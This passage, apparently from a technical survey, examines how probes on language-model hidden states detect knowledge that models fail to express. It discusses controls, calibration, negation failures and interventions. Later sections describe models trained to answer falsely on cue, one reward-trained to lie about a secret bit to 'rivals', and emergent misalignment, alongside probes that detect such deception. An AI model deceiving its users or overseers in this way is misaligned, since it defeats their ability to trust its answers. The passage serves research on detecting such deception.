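A maze task tested whether the comparison could detect a lack of knowledge. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path in the same group, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. The smallest model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance, even though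 the probe had 1,600 trials to learn from.

For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This lead of about 0.12 is larger than in the logic task and is better evidence for a misaligned readout, because the correct answer could not be predicted from the candidates alone. The 1.7B model was a clearer case of miscalibration. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy on the maze task from 52.5 to 70.9 percent.

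### What the text alone gives away

In the logic task, by contrast, an invalid conclusion could sound implausible even to a reader who hadn't seen the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by training the probe on the candidate conclusions alone. Its AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance. When the premises came from another problem, the AUC was 0.828. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusions.

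The type of edit made a large difference. For negated conclusions, the candidate-only probe reached 0.933, so success on them is weak evidence that the model used the premises. When the edit swapped who did what to whom but kept the same words, the candidate-only probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with the premises reached 0.915. Success on these role swaps is much stronger evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with its premises.

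*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares clean and corrupted versions of the same problem, but notes that digits, units and length can still correlate with the label. It therefore also tests its probe on types of error left out of the training data.

Visible clues matter even more when models write their own conclusions. In that setting, a classifier using ten text features beat the probe on the 4B model. Villuri and colleagues also show how careless labelling can make a probe look better than it is. Keyword overlap with the reference counted 15.7 percent of the conclusions as correct, but strict language-model judges accepted only 5.5 percent. With the keyword labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the text classifier 0.870. Keyword labels depend partly on surface features of the text, so anything that tracks those features, including a hidden state, will predict the labels.

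Simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success better than any probe did, even before the models had written anything. The hidden states may still have held knowledge of the right conclusion, but these results couldn't show it. When a model writes freely, the probe should also be compared with a classifier trained on the visible text.

### Why probes and answers disagreed in earlier models

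In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked which kinds of disagreement between the probes and the model's output explained the probes' higher accuracy. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true or false statements (CREAK). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
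| GPT2-XL, output | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

They named three kinds of disagreement between the probe and the output. In "confabulation", the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others. They used "deception", without implying intent, for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right. Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for most disagreements, and only the CREAK dataset had many cases of "deception".

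Liu and colleagues conclude that better calibration largely explains the probes' advantage, though they don't quantify its share. Answers given a well-calibrated score of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time, and the probes came much closer to this than the models' outputs did. If the output gives a wrong answer a high score and the probe gives the right one 55 percent, the probe does better, even though its score barely separates right from wrong.

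Like the probes, the fine-tuned GPT2-XL had learned from labelled examples. It was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Stephen Casper, one of the team, said in a talk about the work that the fine-tuned model also did better than a probe trained for contrast consistency instead of on labels.

The CREAK results could also involve a threshold offset. Both models' answers were close to chance, as they would be if the models favoured "true" or "false" regardless of the statement. Accuracy and calibration can't show whether this happened, but the AUC of the margin could. An offset is a less likely explanation on SciQ, where the output method compared two candidate answers and the probes still scored 2.7 and 4.5 points higher.

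The outputs also contained information that the probes missed. A weighted average of the two predictions, with the weight chosen on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, it raised accuracy from 88.6 to 90.5 percent.

For these reasons, a difference in accuracy doesn't measure how much hidden knowledge a model has. In the same talk, Casper gave the example of a model that answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a probe that is right on 75 percent. As with contrast-consistent search, the probe must have corrected the model on at least 5 percent of the questions, but it may have corrected all 30 percent that the model got wrong and overturned 25 percent that the model got right. After comparing the answers question by question, we should check how many of the probe's corrections the margin would also have made with a better threshold.

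### What could explain the 40 percent gap on factual questions

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That conclusion fits their logic task, but a threshold offset can't explain the result in Gekhman and colleagues, where the probe's average K was 40 percent higher than that of the best output score. An offset adds the same amount to every candidate's margin, so it can't change their order, and K depends only on order.

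For example, Gemma's P(True) scores on the Volvo question, converted to margins, are about 3.9 for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", 2.8 for "BMW" and 2.5 for "Volvo". Raising the threshold from zero to 3 correctly rejects "BMW", but it also rejects "Volvo" and still accepts "BMW Group". K stays at 0.625 wherever we put the threshold.

Even an offset that varied between questions would leave K unchanged, because K compares only answers to the same question. Such an offset could lower an AUC that pools many questions, since a wrong answer to one question might score higher than a right answer to another. The gap in K must come from something that changes the order of candidate answers within a question.

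A bias towards familiar candidates could cause this. "BMW" may get a high P(True) partly because the model finds it a likely answer, and a small penalty for likelihood would correct that. If we subtract 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each candidate's generation probability from the margin, "Volvo" moves above "BMW", "Volvo Buses" moves above "BMW Group", and K rises to 0.875 without any access to hidden states. Because we picked this weight to suit one question, the result is only weak evidence for the penalty, which might make things worse on other questions. Researchers could fit the weight on separate questions and see whether the penalty helps.

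The output scores may also have been weaker than necessary. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if the probe beats every possible output score, but they tested three. They computed P(True) from a prompt that asked for "A" if the answer was correct and "B" if it wasn't. Similarly arbitrary symbols reversed the 4B model's margin. A full reversal is unlikely here, because P(True) beat the other output scores in every setting, but the letters could still have added noise. Averaging over both letter orders, and over words such as "True" and "False", would test this.

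The probe also learned from 2,000 questions, while the output scores had no training. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. On HaluBench, a benchmark for detecting false answers, supervised probes on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.60 for P(True). A classifier trained on statistics of the token probabilities, without hidden states, reached 0.76, closing about half the gap. A control that used only text similarity scored 0.77, which suggests that clues visible in the text also contributed. This test pooled answers to different questions, so it doesn't measure K, but it shows that P(True) can be a weak baseline even for a large model.

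The probe's advantage also depends on the task. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* found that on four of five knowledge benchmarks, the probe's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the model's own. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe was about 20 points more accurate for both models in the main comparison. A gap may therefore be more likely when a wrong answer is tempting. Gekhman and colleagues took their wrong candidates from the model's own samples, so many of them were probably tempting too.

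Model size doesn't explain the difference between the studies. Gekhman and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size at which Villuri and colleagues found that the probe did almost no better than the model's own output scores. The probe's advantage also varied widely among models of that size, and nobody has isolated the cause.

A misaligned readout could also rank candidate answers in the wrong order, and the multiple-choice study provides some support for this. Its intervention, KAPPA, changes hidden states so that the model's upcoming choice matches the option the probe scores highest. With Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, this raised accuracy from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the probe's 76.3 percent, so the later layers could evidently turn the altered states into right answers. But KAPPA relies on a probe trained with labels, and part of the gain may come from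 what the probe learned from them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a score that combines generation probability with several versions of P(True), using the same 2,000 questions as the probe. If the probe still had a higher K than this score on the test questions, the case for a misaligned readout would be much stronger. A trained output score might entirely close the gap for Llama, which was only 14 percent.

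## Ruling out a probe that works out the answer itself or reads something other than truth

A probe can outperform every output score without reading the model's knowledge. It may have learned the task from its training labels, or it may track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar an answer is. Researchers have controls for both errors, and most require little more than retraining the probe on different labels or testing it on different questions.

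### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's 2019 check uses a **control task**, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. A probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For questions about which company makes a product, we could toss a coin once for each company and label every answer naming that company "right" after heads and "wrong" after tails, whatever the product. Suppose a linear probe gets 85 percent on the real labels and 60 percent on the coin-toss labels, while a small neural network gets 88 and 84 percent. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is 25 points for the linear probe and 4 for the network. The network is slightly more accurate on the real labels, but its result is weaker evidence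 because it could have got nearly the same score by memorising a label for each company.

The random labels must be consistent for this to work. If we tossed a coin separately for each question–answer pair and tested on new questions, no probe could beat 50 percent on the control task. Every accurate probe would then appear selective, including one that had memorised company names.

Keeping the test facts out of the training set, as Gekhman and colleagues did, stops a probe from learning those facts, but the probe can still learn patterns that hold across a type of question. For example, a product's name often includes its maker's name. Both correct answers to the Volvo B58 question repeat a word from the question, so a probe that gives higher scores for this overlap would rank them above "BMW" without any information about the B58. One test is to ask the same question about an invented bus,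 such as the "Volvo Q93". If the probe ranks the candidates in the same order, the original ranking is poor evidence that the model knew who makes the B58.

Leaving a whole relation out of training is a stricter test. We could train the probe on questions about marriages, record labels and authors, and test it only on questions about manufacturers. Gekhman and colleagues used the same four kinds of question for training and testing, so their results don't show whether the probe would work on a fifth kind.

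Another control is to run the same texts through a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has learned no facts, so if a probe trained on its hidden states ranks right answers highly on held-out questions, the probe must be using cues in the text. A probe on the original model should therefore score much higher than one on the copy.

An informal experiment from 2026 combined several of these controls. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read about 4,000 invented logs of a login system that locks an account after three failed attempts and resets the count at logout. The logs never stated whether the account was locked. A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified which of six states the login system was in with 88.6 percent accuracy, compared with 76.9 percent for a classifier that saw only the text. The probe did much worse on an untrained copy of the model. But probes on early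 layers could also learn meaningless labels based on the phrasing of the logs, so the experimenter used layer 18 even though layer 4 gave the highest accuracy.

The experiment also had an **order-blind baseline**, the best score possible from counting events while ignoring their order. A login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, and the reverse order leaves the user logged in, so counts alone can't separate the two. Where order mattered, the baseline was 60.4 percent and the probe scored 80.8 percent, so the probe must have read something about the order of events. It may not have read the full state, because a probe that detected only the latest login or logout could also beat the baseline.

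### Could the probe add the numbers itself?

A probe can't work out who made a bus from the question alone, unless the bus's name reveals the maker. It might be able to work out a sum, because the question contains both numbers.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 652+185 and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum. They balanced the 800 additions so that the model got this digit right about half the time.

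In the last layers, three of the four probe types were more than 90 percent accurate. A probe that could read only the digit the model was about to write would have been right about half the time. Even if these probes made no errors on the additions the model got right, they must still have found the correct digit in roughly 80 percent of the additions it got wrong.

Even a simple probe could do the addition itself. If one number in the hidden state were 652 and another were 185, a linear probe could give both a weight of 1 and get 837. Sun and colleagues therefore checked at which layer probes could read the two input numbers. At layer 5, probes could already read each digit with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to get the sum there too, but they could read it reliably only in much deeper layers.

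This suggests that the model did most of the computation between those layers. Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into the right output than reading a clean copy of the correct sum from the hidden states.

A probe might also do only the last step of the calculation. In 652+285, the hundreds digits add up to 8, and the tens digits carry 1, so the sum starts with 9. The model might represent the 8 and the carry separately without adding them, and the probe might then add them. In that case the model would not have computed the answer, so the failure would not meet the definition of knowledge-suppressed. Comparing additions that need a carry with those that don't would help test this.

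The probes also worked in a format they were not trained on. Error detectors trained on bare additions spotted wrong intermediate results with more than 80 percent accuracy when the model solved word problems by writing out each addition. A probe that relied only on features of one prompt format would probably have done worse.

### Familiarity instead of truth

A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. It may also name any plausible city when asked about someone it has no information on. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether hidden states distinguish both kinds of error from correct answers.

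They gave two models 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata facts and recorded one answer to each. For the wrong answers, they stopped the later tokens from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject, and otherwise as ungrounded. About 16 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors were association-driven.

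The table shows the AUC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Score | Llama, association-driven | Llama, ungrounded | Mistral, association-driven | Mistral, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

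Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The difficulty also appeared when they fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. Llama learned to refuse 82 percent of the ungrounded cases when trained on that kind, but only 33 percent of the association-driven cases when trained on those.

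The word "mainly" matters because an AUC of 0.69 is still well above chance. The last-token probe also used only the final layer, and a middle layer might have done better. Association-driven errors are defined as errors that depend heavily on the subject, so some of their similarity to correct answers follows from the definition. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their measurements of attention, but found the same pattern when they disrupted other parts of the computation.

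Their test compares answers to different questions, so it doesn't directly measure how well a probe ranks candidate answers to the same question. The subject's popularity can't help with that ranking because it is the same for every candidate. But the model associates some candidates with the subject more strongly than others, and a probe could rank them by the strength of that association rather than by truth.

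Suppose a question has one right answer and 20 wrong ones. The model associates two of the wrong answers with the subject more strongly than the right one, and the other 18 hardly at all. A probe that measures only association would rank the right answer third, giving a high K of 0.90 but a K* of 0. K would also be 0 if we counted only the two strongly associated wrong answers. Researchers should therefore report K separately for the wrong answers that the model gives most often.

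The Volvo result passes this test because a probe that followed the model's strongest association would have ranked "BMW" first. Word overlap could still explain the result.

### Probes that work on only one kind of statement

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether truth probes work on negated statements (*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of their 2024 paper). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B and trained them on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well on topics left out of training, but five of the six did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

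Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original, positive versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about another topic. Performance was still poor. They argue that a probe may learn a property that coincides with truth in its training data, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. More varied data can rule out some of these properties but not all of them, because researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence.

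Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the problem depends on the layer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones.

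These probes seem to have detected whether the city and country belong together. A correct pairing makes a statement true only if the statement doesn't contain "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Researchers usually choose a layer by its score on held-out questions of the same kind, which would not have revealed the problem, so they should also compare layers on negated or reworded questions.

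Probes transfer well between some tasks and poorly between others. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones. Equations and statements about cities have few visible features in common, so this is good evidence that the probe detects something general. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country reached only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, which shows that the information was present but the first probe did not detect it.

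Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the others. The same probes did little better than guessing (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic answers, in which the model had changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

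A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic answers. So a direction that works across these cases exists, but training on one kind of statement doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues suggest that models have many truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement.

The failure on sycophantic answers is a problem for the diagnosis, because a model can fail to express what it knows when the prompt pushes it toward another answer. A probe trained only on neutral questions might miss these cases and make it look as if the model lacks the knowledge. Its training data should therefore include prompts like the one that produced the error.

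Probes can also be less accurate on answers that the model wrote itself. Servedio and colleagues reproduced earlier probes on Llama 2 7B and got about 83 percent accuracy on statements built from templates. They then used the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, keeping only questions that it answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained on similar answers were only 59 percent accurate at the same layer.

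This test may understate what the model knew. The probes appear to have used the last token of each response, and Orgad and colleagues showed that probes often work better on the tokens that contain the answer. The model also answered the selected questions inconsistently, so it may have known many of the facts only weakly. Still, a probe's accuracy on template statements is a poor guide to how well it will judge a model's real answers.

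Irrelevant text can change a probe's score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed different premises before a statement and measured how much each changed the score. With Llama 2 7B and probes trained without premises, a premise made of random characters often had about as large an effect as a relevant one. Training the probes with premises roughly halved the problem. When we rank candidate answers, the text before the candidate should therefore be identical for all of them.

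### Information the model doesn't use

Whether the model uses what a probe reads is a separate question, which researchers test by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction.

Schouten and colleagues did this with short chains of reasoning. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. A premise states that December falls in New York's winter, and a conclusion states that "December" is the correct answer. If the model uses the direction to represent truth, making the premise look less true should make the conclusion look less true too.

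They moved the premise's hidden states backwards along the direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, without changing the text. The probe's score fell by at most about ten percentage points for conclusions that followed from the premise, and rose for conclusions that contradicted it. So the model's later computation depends on where the premise lies along this direction, which probe accuracy alone could not have shown.

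The effect was modest, and the experiment measured it with another probe score, not the model's answer. The experiment shows that the model uses the direction when it relates one statement to another, but not that moving along the direction would correct a wrong answer.

The most accurate probe may not find the direction that the model uses most. In this experiment, the direction found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones. Yet on the smaller Llama 2 7B, logistic regression was more accurate, at 95 to 96 percent compared with 89 percent.

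Ying and colleagues measured the effect on answers more directly. They paired the right answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong one of the same type and compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 8B gave them. They then added a truth direction to the computation at one of the middle layers. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log of the right-to-wrong probability ratio by 0.05 on average, making the right answer about 5 percent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. A direction that detects truth well across many subjects may therefore be bad for correcting answers.

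The intervention had almost no effect where the model already favoured the wrong answer. Those are the cases we want to diagnose, so a causal effect measured on questions the model gets right may not carry over to its failures. Researchers should run the intervention on the failed questions and check the model's output, then repeat it with random directions of the same length, because any large enough change to a hidden state can alter an answer.

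The arithmetic study shows that a probe can read an answer without helping much to correct the model's mistakes. Sun and colleagues used their probes to flag suspicious steps in the model's written solutions, then prompted the model to retry those steps. This corrected at most 11 percent of the wrong steps, although it left the correct ones intact.

### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

A probe may find nothing because the information is arranged in a shape the probe can't read. In the arithmetic study, the probe that did badly at every layer predicted the digit from a single weighted sum of the model's activations, which works only if the digits lie in order along a line. But the model seems to arrange them in a circle, with 9 next to 0. A probe that used two weighted sums as coordinates and converted the angle into a digit, so that 108 degrees meant 3, was more than 90 percent accurate.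 A researcher who used only the first probe would have concluded that the model had no trace of the correct answer.

A probe can also miss information about truth by reading the wrong layer or token. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple statements about cities could be read in early to middle layers, but the truth of equations only in much later ones. They read only the final token and note that they can't rule out information spread across several tokens or stored non-linearly.

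Sometimes the model hasn't computed the answer yet when researchers apply the probe. For example, a model may be unable to evaluate (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) in one pass but able to do it after writing down 52 and 4. A probe applied at the end of the question would then correctly detect no answer, even though the model knows enough arithmetic and only needs to write out its steps. Researchers should therefore repeat the test after the model has written out its reasoning.

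In the login experiment, the probe often confused accounts that had two failed attempts with locked accounts, and where order mattered it told them apart only 50.8 percent of the time. This could have meant that the model had miscounted, or that it had kept no count and the probe was guessing. To test this, the experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them wherever the original had been wrong. If the model had held a clear but mistaken count, the new probes should usually have read the same wrong state. They agreed only 34 percent of the time, which suggests guessing. This check can't rule out a count stored in a form that none of the probes could read.

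A probe's failure to find knowledge is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the probe more reliably detects knowledge that is there. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are knowledge-suppressed and the probe almost never gives a false positive. If the probe detects 60 percent of the suppressed cases, a wrong answer on which it finds nothing still has about a 29 percent chance of being suppressed. If it detects 95 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

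As with contrast-consistent search, we can estimate the detection rate from questions that the model answers correctly. This estimate will probably be too high, since the model may represent facts more weakly or in a different form when it fails to express them.

### Which control supports which claim

The controls below assume that the probe has already beaten the best output score and a classifier that sees only the text.

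| Control | Result to look for | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random but consistent labels | Much lower accuracy than on the real labels | The probe isn't just memorising names |
| Held-out facts and relations | The right answers still rank first | The probe didn't learn these facts, or habits of one relation, from its labels |
| Untrained copy of the model | A much lower score | The signal depends on what the model learned in training |
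| Invented subjects | The ranking disappears | The wording of the question doesn't give the answer away |
| Reading the inputs at each layer | The answer becomes readable well after the inputs | The model did most of the computation |
| Order-blind baseline | The probe beats it | The hidden states reflect the order of events |
| Only the most tempting wrong answers | K stays high | The probe reads more than familiarity |
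| Negated, reworded and misleading prompts | AUC stays high | The probe isn't tied to one kind of statement |
| Moving the hidden state along the direction | The right answer gains more than with random directions | The model can use this information in its answer |
| Other layers, tokens and probe types, with and without reasoning | All fail, though they succeed on questions the model gets right | The model probably lacks the knowledge |

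## Testing probes on models whose knowledge is known in advance

When a probe ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", researchers can't look up whether the model really held that fact. Controls only make other explanations less likely. To test the probe against a known answer, researchers can build a model that holds the right answer but gives a wrong one on cue, then check whether the probe finds the right one. They can also use facts the model can't have learned, where a good probe should find nothing.

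### Models that err when the prompt mentions Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer questions in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to follow a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it named "Bob". Under Bob's rule for addition, a proposed sum counts as correct only if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so 937 counts as correct for 652 + 185 and 837 does not. For questions about regional capitals, the region's most populous city counts as the capital. The team created 12 such datasets, whose questions all had two possible answers, and fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

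They then trained probes on prompts that named Alice, with the right answers as labels, and tested them on prompts that named Bob. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the right answer while the model gave Bob's. In later layers, the results were less predictable, and some probes tracked the model's output instead.

Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the first layer where the probe's AUC exceeds chance by at least 95 percent of the margin at the best layer. If the best AUC is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. This layer is often earlier than the highest-scoring one, which is the usual choice. The rule also requires only prompts that the model answers correctly, so a researcher can apply it without knowing in advance where the model errs.

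To compare methods, the team calculated how much of the gap between wrong and right answers each probe recovered on Bob's prompts:

recovery = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average AUC of a final-layer probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, which was 0.53. The ceiling is the average AUC of one trained on Alice's prompts to predict the right answers, which was 0.89. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap, for an AUC of about 0.85. Logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81 percent, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) recovered 66 percent. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, the best method still recovered 75 percent.

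CCS had the advantage of rarely switching to follow the model's output. Its score on Alice's prompts was also a good guide to its score on Bob's, whereas supervised probes that did equally well on Alice's prompts could do very differently on Bob's.

Probes trained on Bob's prompts to predict his wrong answers also failed to predict the model's output when the prompt named Alice. This suggests that they were still detecting Bob's rule, and that the models represented both answers whichever name appeared. Here the training labels determined which of the two answers a probe found, so an answer that a probe finds is not necessarily one the model treats as true.

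### When the right answer and the model's answer coincide

Mallen and colleagues noticed that their model answers correctly whenever the prompt names Alice, so a probe trained on those prompts could be learning either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this ambiguity can be badly misleading.

The experiment is a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite. There are four possible cases, and the last two columns show what each kind of probe would output:

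| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the model should give | Probe that reads the bit | Probe that reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two probes agree on both ally rows, so training on allies alone can't determine which one we get, however many examples we use. They always disagree on the rival rows. As detectors of the secret bit, the first has an AUC of 1 on rivals and the second has an AUC of 0. In general, if a probe trained on allies has an AUC of *a* for the secret bit on rivals, it has an AUC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls the complete overlap of the two labels on allies **perfect aliasing**.

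Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, until it gave rivals the false answer in every trial tested. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. The model still represented the bit, since a second kind of probe reached 1.000 on the same held-out trials and could read the bit from layer 4 onwards. This second kind was trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label. A researcher who saw only the first probe's score could easily conclude that the model had hidden the bit or stopped representing it. The probes trained on allies also read the bit perfectly at some earlier layers, and their predictions reversed only at later ones, much as in the experiment with Alice and Bob.

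Reversing the first probe would turn its 0.006 into 0.994, but the reversed probe would presumably be wrong about allies. The second probe learned to rank both groups correctly, and it can't have done so just by combining the prescribed answer with the asker's identity. The bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. This relation is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the asker's identity can reproduce.

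The ambiguity doesn't always produce a reversal. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, so they answered falsely about half the time. Probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting error rates separately for each true answer, since an overall rate near 50 percent can hide that a model always gives the same answer.

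Retraining a probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B system prompts that told it, in different words, how to treat rivals. Across 14 prompts, a single probe trained under a reference prompt and left unchanged had AUCs on rivals from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes retrained on allies for each prompt had AUCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, which could be misread as some prompts making the model lose the bit. Under one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out allies.

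The main result has two limits. The second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

Jayabahu tested whether the probe was just detecting a word copied from the prompt, using prompts that give two numbers and a rule for working out the bit from them. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it was not just detecting a copied word. But when the test was repeated, the model gave false answers to only 55 percent of rivals and correct answers to only 73 percent of allies, and three attempts to train a model on this version with rewards failed. Probes trained on stated bits also transferred badly to inferred ones, with an AUC as low as 0.282. The clean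 result therefore applies to information the model has just been given, which is quite different from a fact it learned in training.

### Training data that separates the two

A probe can learn to distinguish the right answer from the model's answer only from examples where the two differ, labelled with the right answer. Jayabahu also changed which letters stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write.

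The factual study by Gekhman and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because every right answer in the probe's training data was also the model's own top answer. This doesn't undermine the Volvo result, where the probe ranked the model's own answer near the bottom. But when a probe scores the model's wrong answer above the right one, it may be detecting what the model is about to output while the right answer is encoded elsewhere in the same hidden state. A knowledge-suppressed failure would then be misclassified as knowledge-absent.

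One remedy is to add questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and wrongly under a misleading one. The model can evidently produce the correct answers, so the probe isn't being trained on facts the model lacks. Adding questions that the model always fails is riskier, because the model may lack some of those facts. Mixing successes and failures also stops likelihood from matching the labels.

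### Wrong answers given in a role

A model can also give wrong answers because it is playing a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. They tested false statements each character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

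They compared several ways of changing Llama 3.3 70B. The lightest form of training used 300 answers written in character. A deeper form, Open Character Training, used a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then the model's own descriptions of itself in that role. For comparison, they included a model with **emergent misalignment**, which occurs when training on narrow harmful material makes a model malicious more broadly. This model was trained on bad medical advice and tested on different falsehoods from the others. The change in score shown is for the falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible.

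| Training | Change in probe score | Stands by false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | about +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

A system prompt alone made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but it also changed the internal scores little. When a prompt or light training causes wrong answers, the model therefore mostly seems to have the knowledge but not express it. Deeper training also raises the internal score for the false claim, so those wrong answers may not be only a failure to express knowledge.

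Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Their results give some reason for concern. After the light training, the falsehoods that a character would have believed scored an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they probably averaged about 0.38 beforehand. Many of these claims were once respectable science and still sound plausible, but a probe that tracked only truth should have scored them closer to 0. The scores still had some connection with behaviour, since the model defended about 27 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation above the mean and about 7 percent of those that scored one standard deviation below.

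The choice of layer also mattered here. The team trained the probes on plain text and tested them on statements in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, the probes still separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 they did no better than chance. A researcher who picked a middle layer based on the Alice and Bob results would have missed information that was readable at the later layer.

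### Facts the model could not have learned

A diagnosis also needs a false-positive rate, which is how often a probe ranks the right answer first when the model lacks the fact. *LUMOS* comes close to measuring this rate because it uses OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The paper asked four-option questions about facts in that data and about events after 25 March 2025, which were too recent for the models to know about. As a precaution, it kept a question about these later events only if models of all three sizes had failed it every time without seeing the options.

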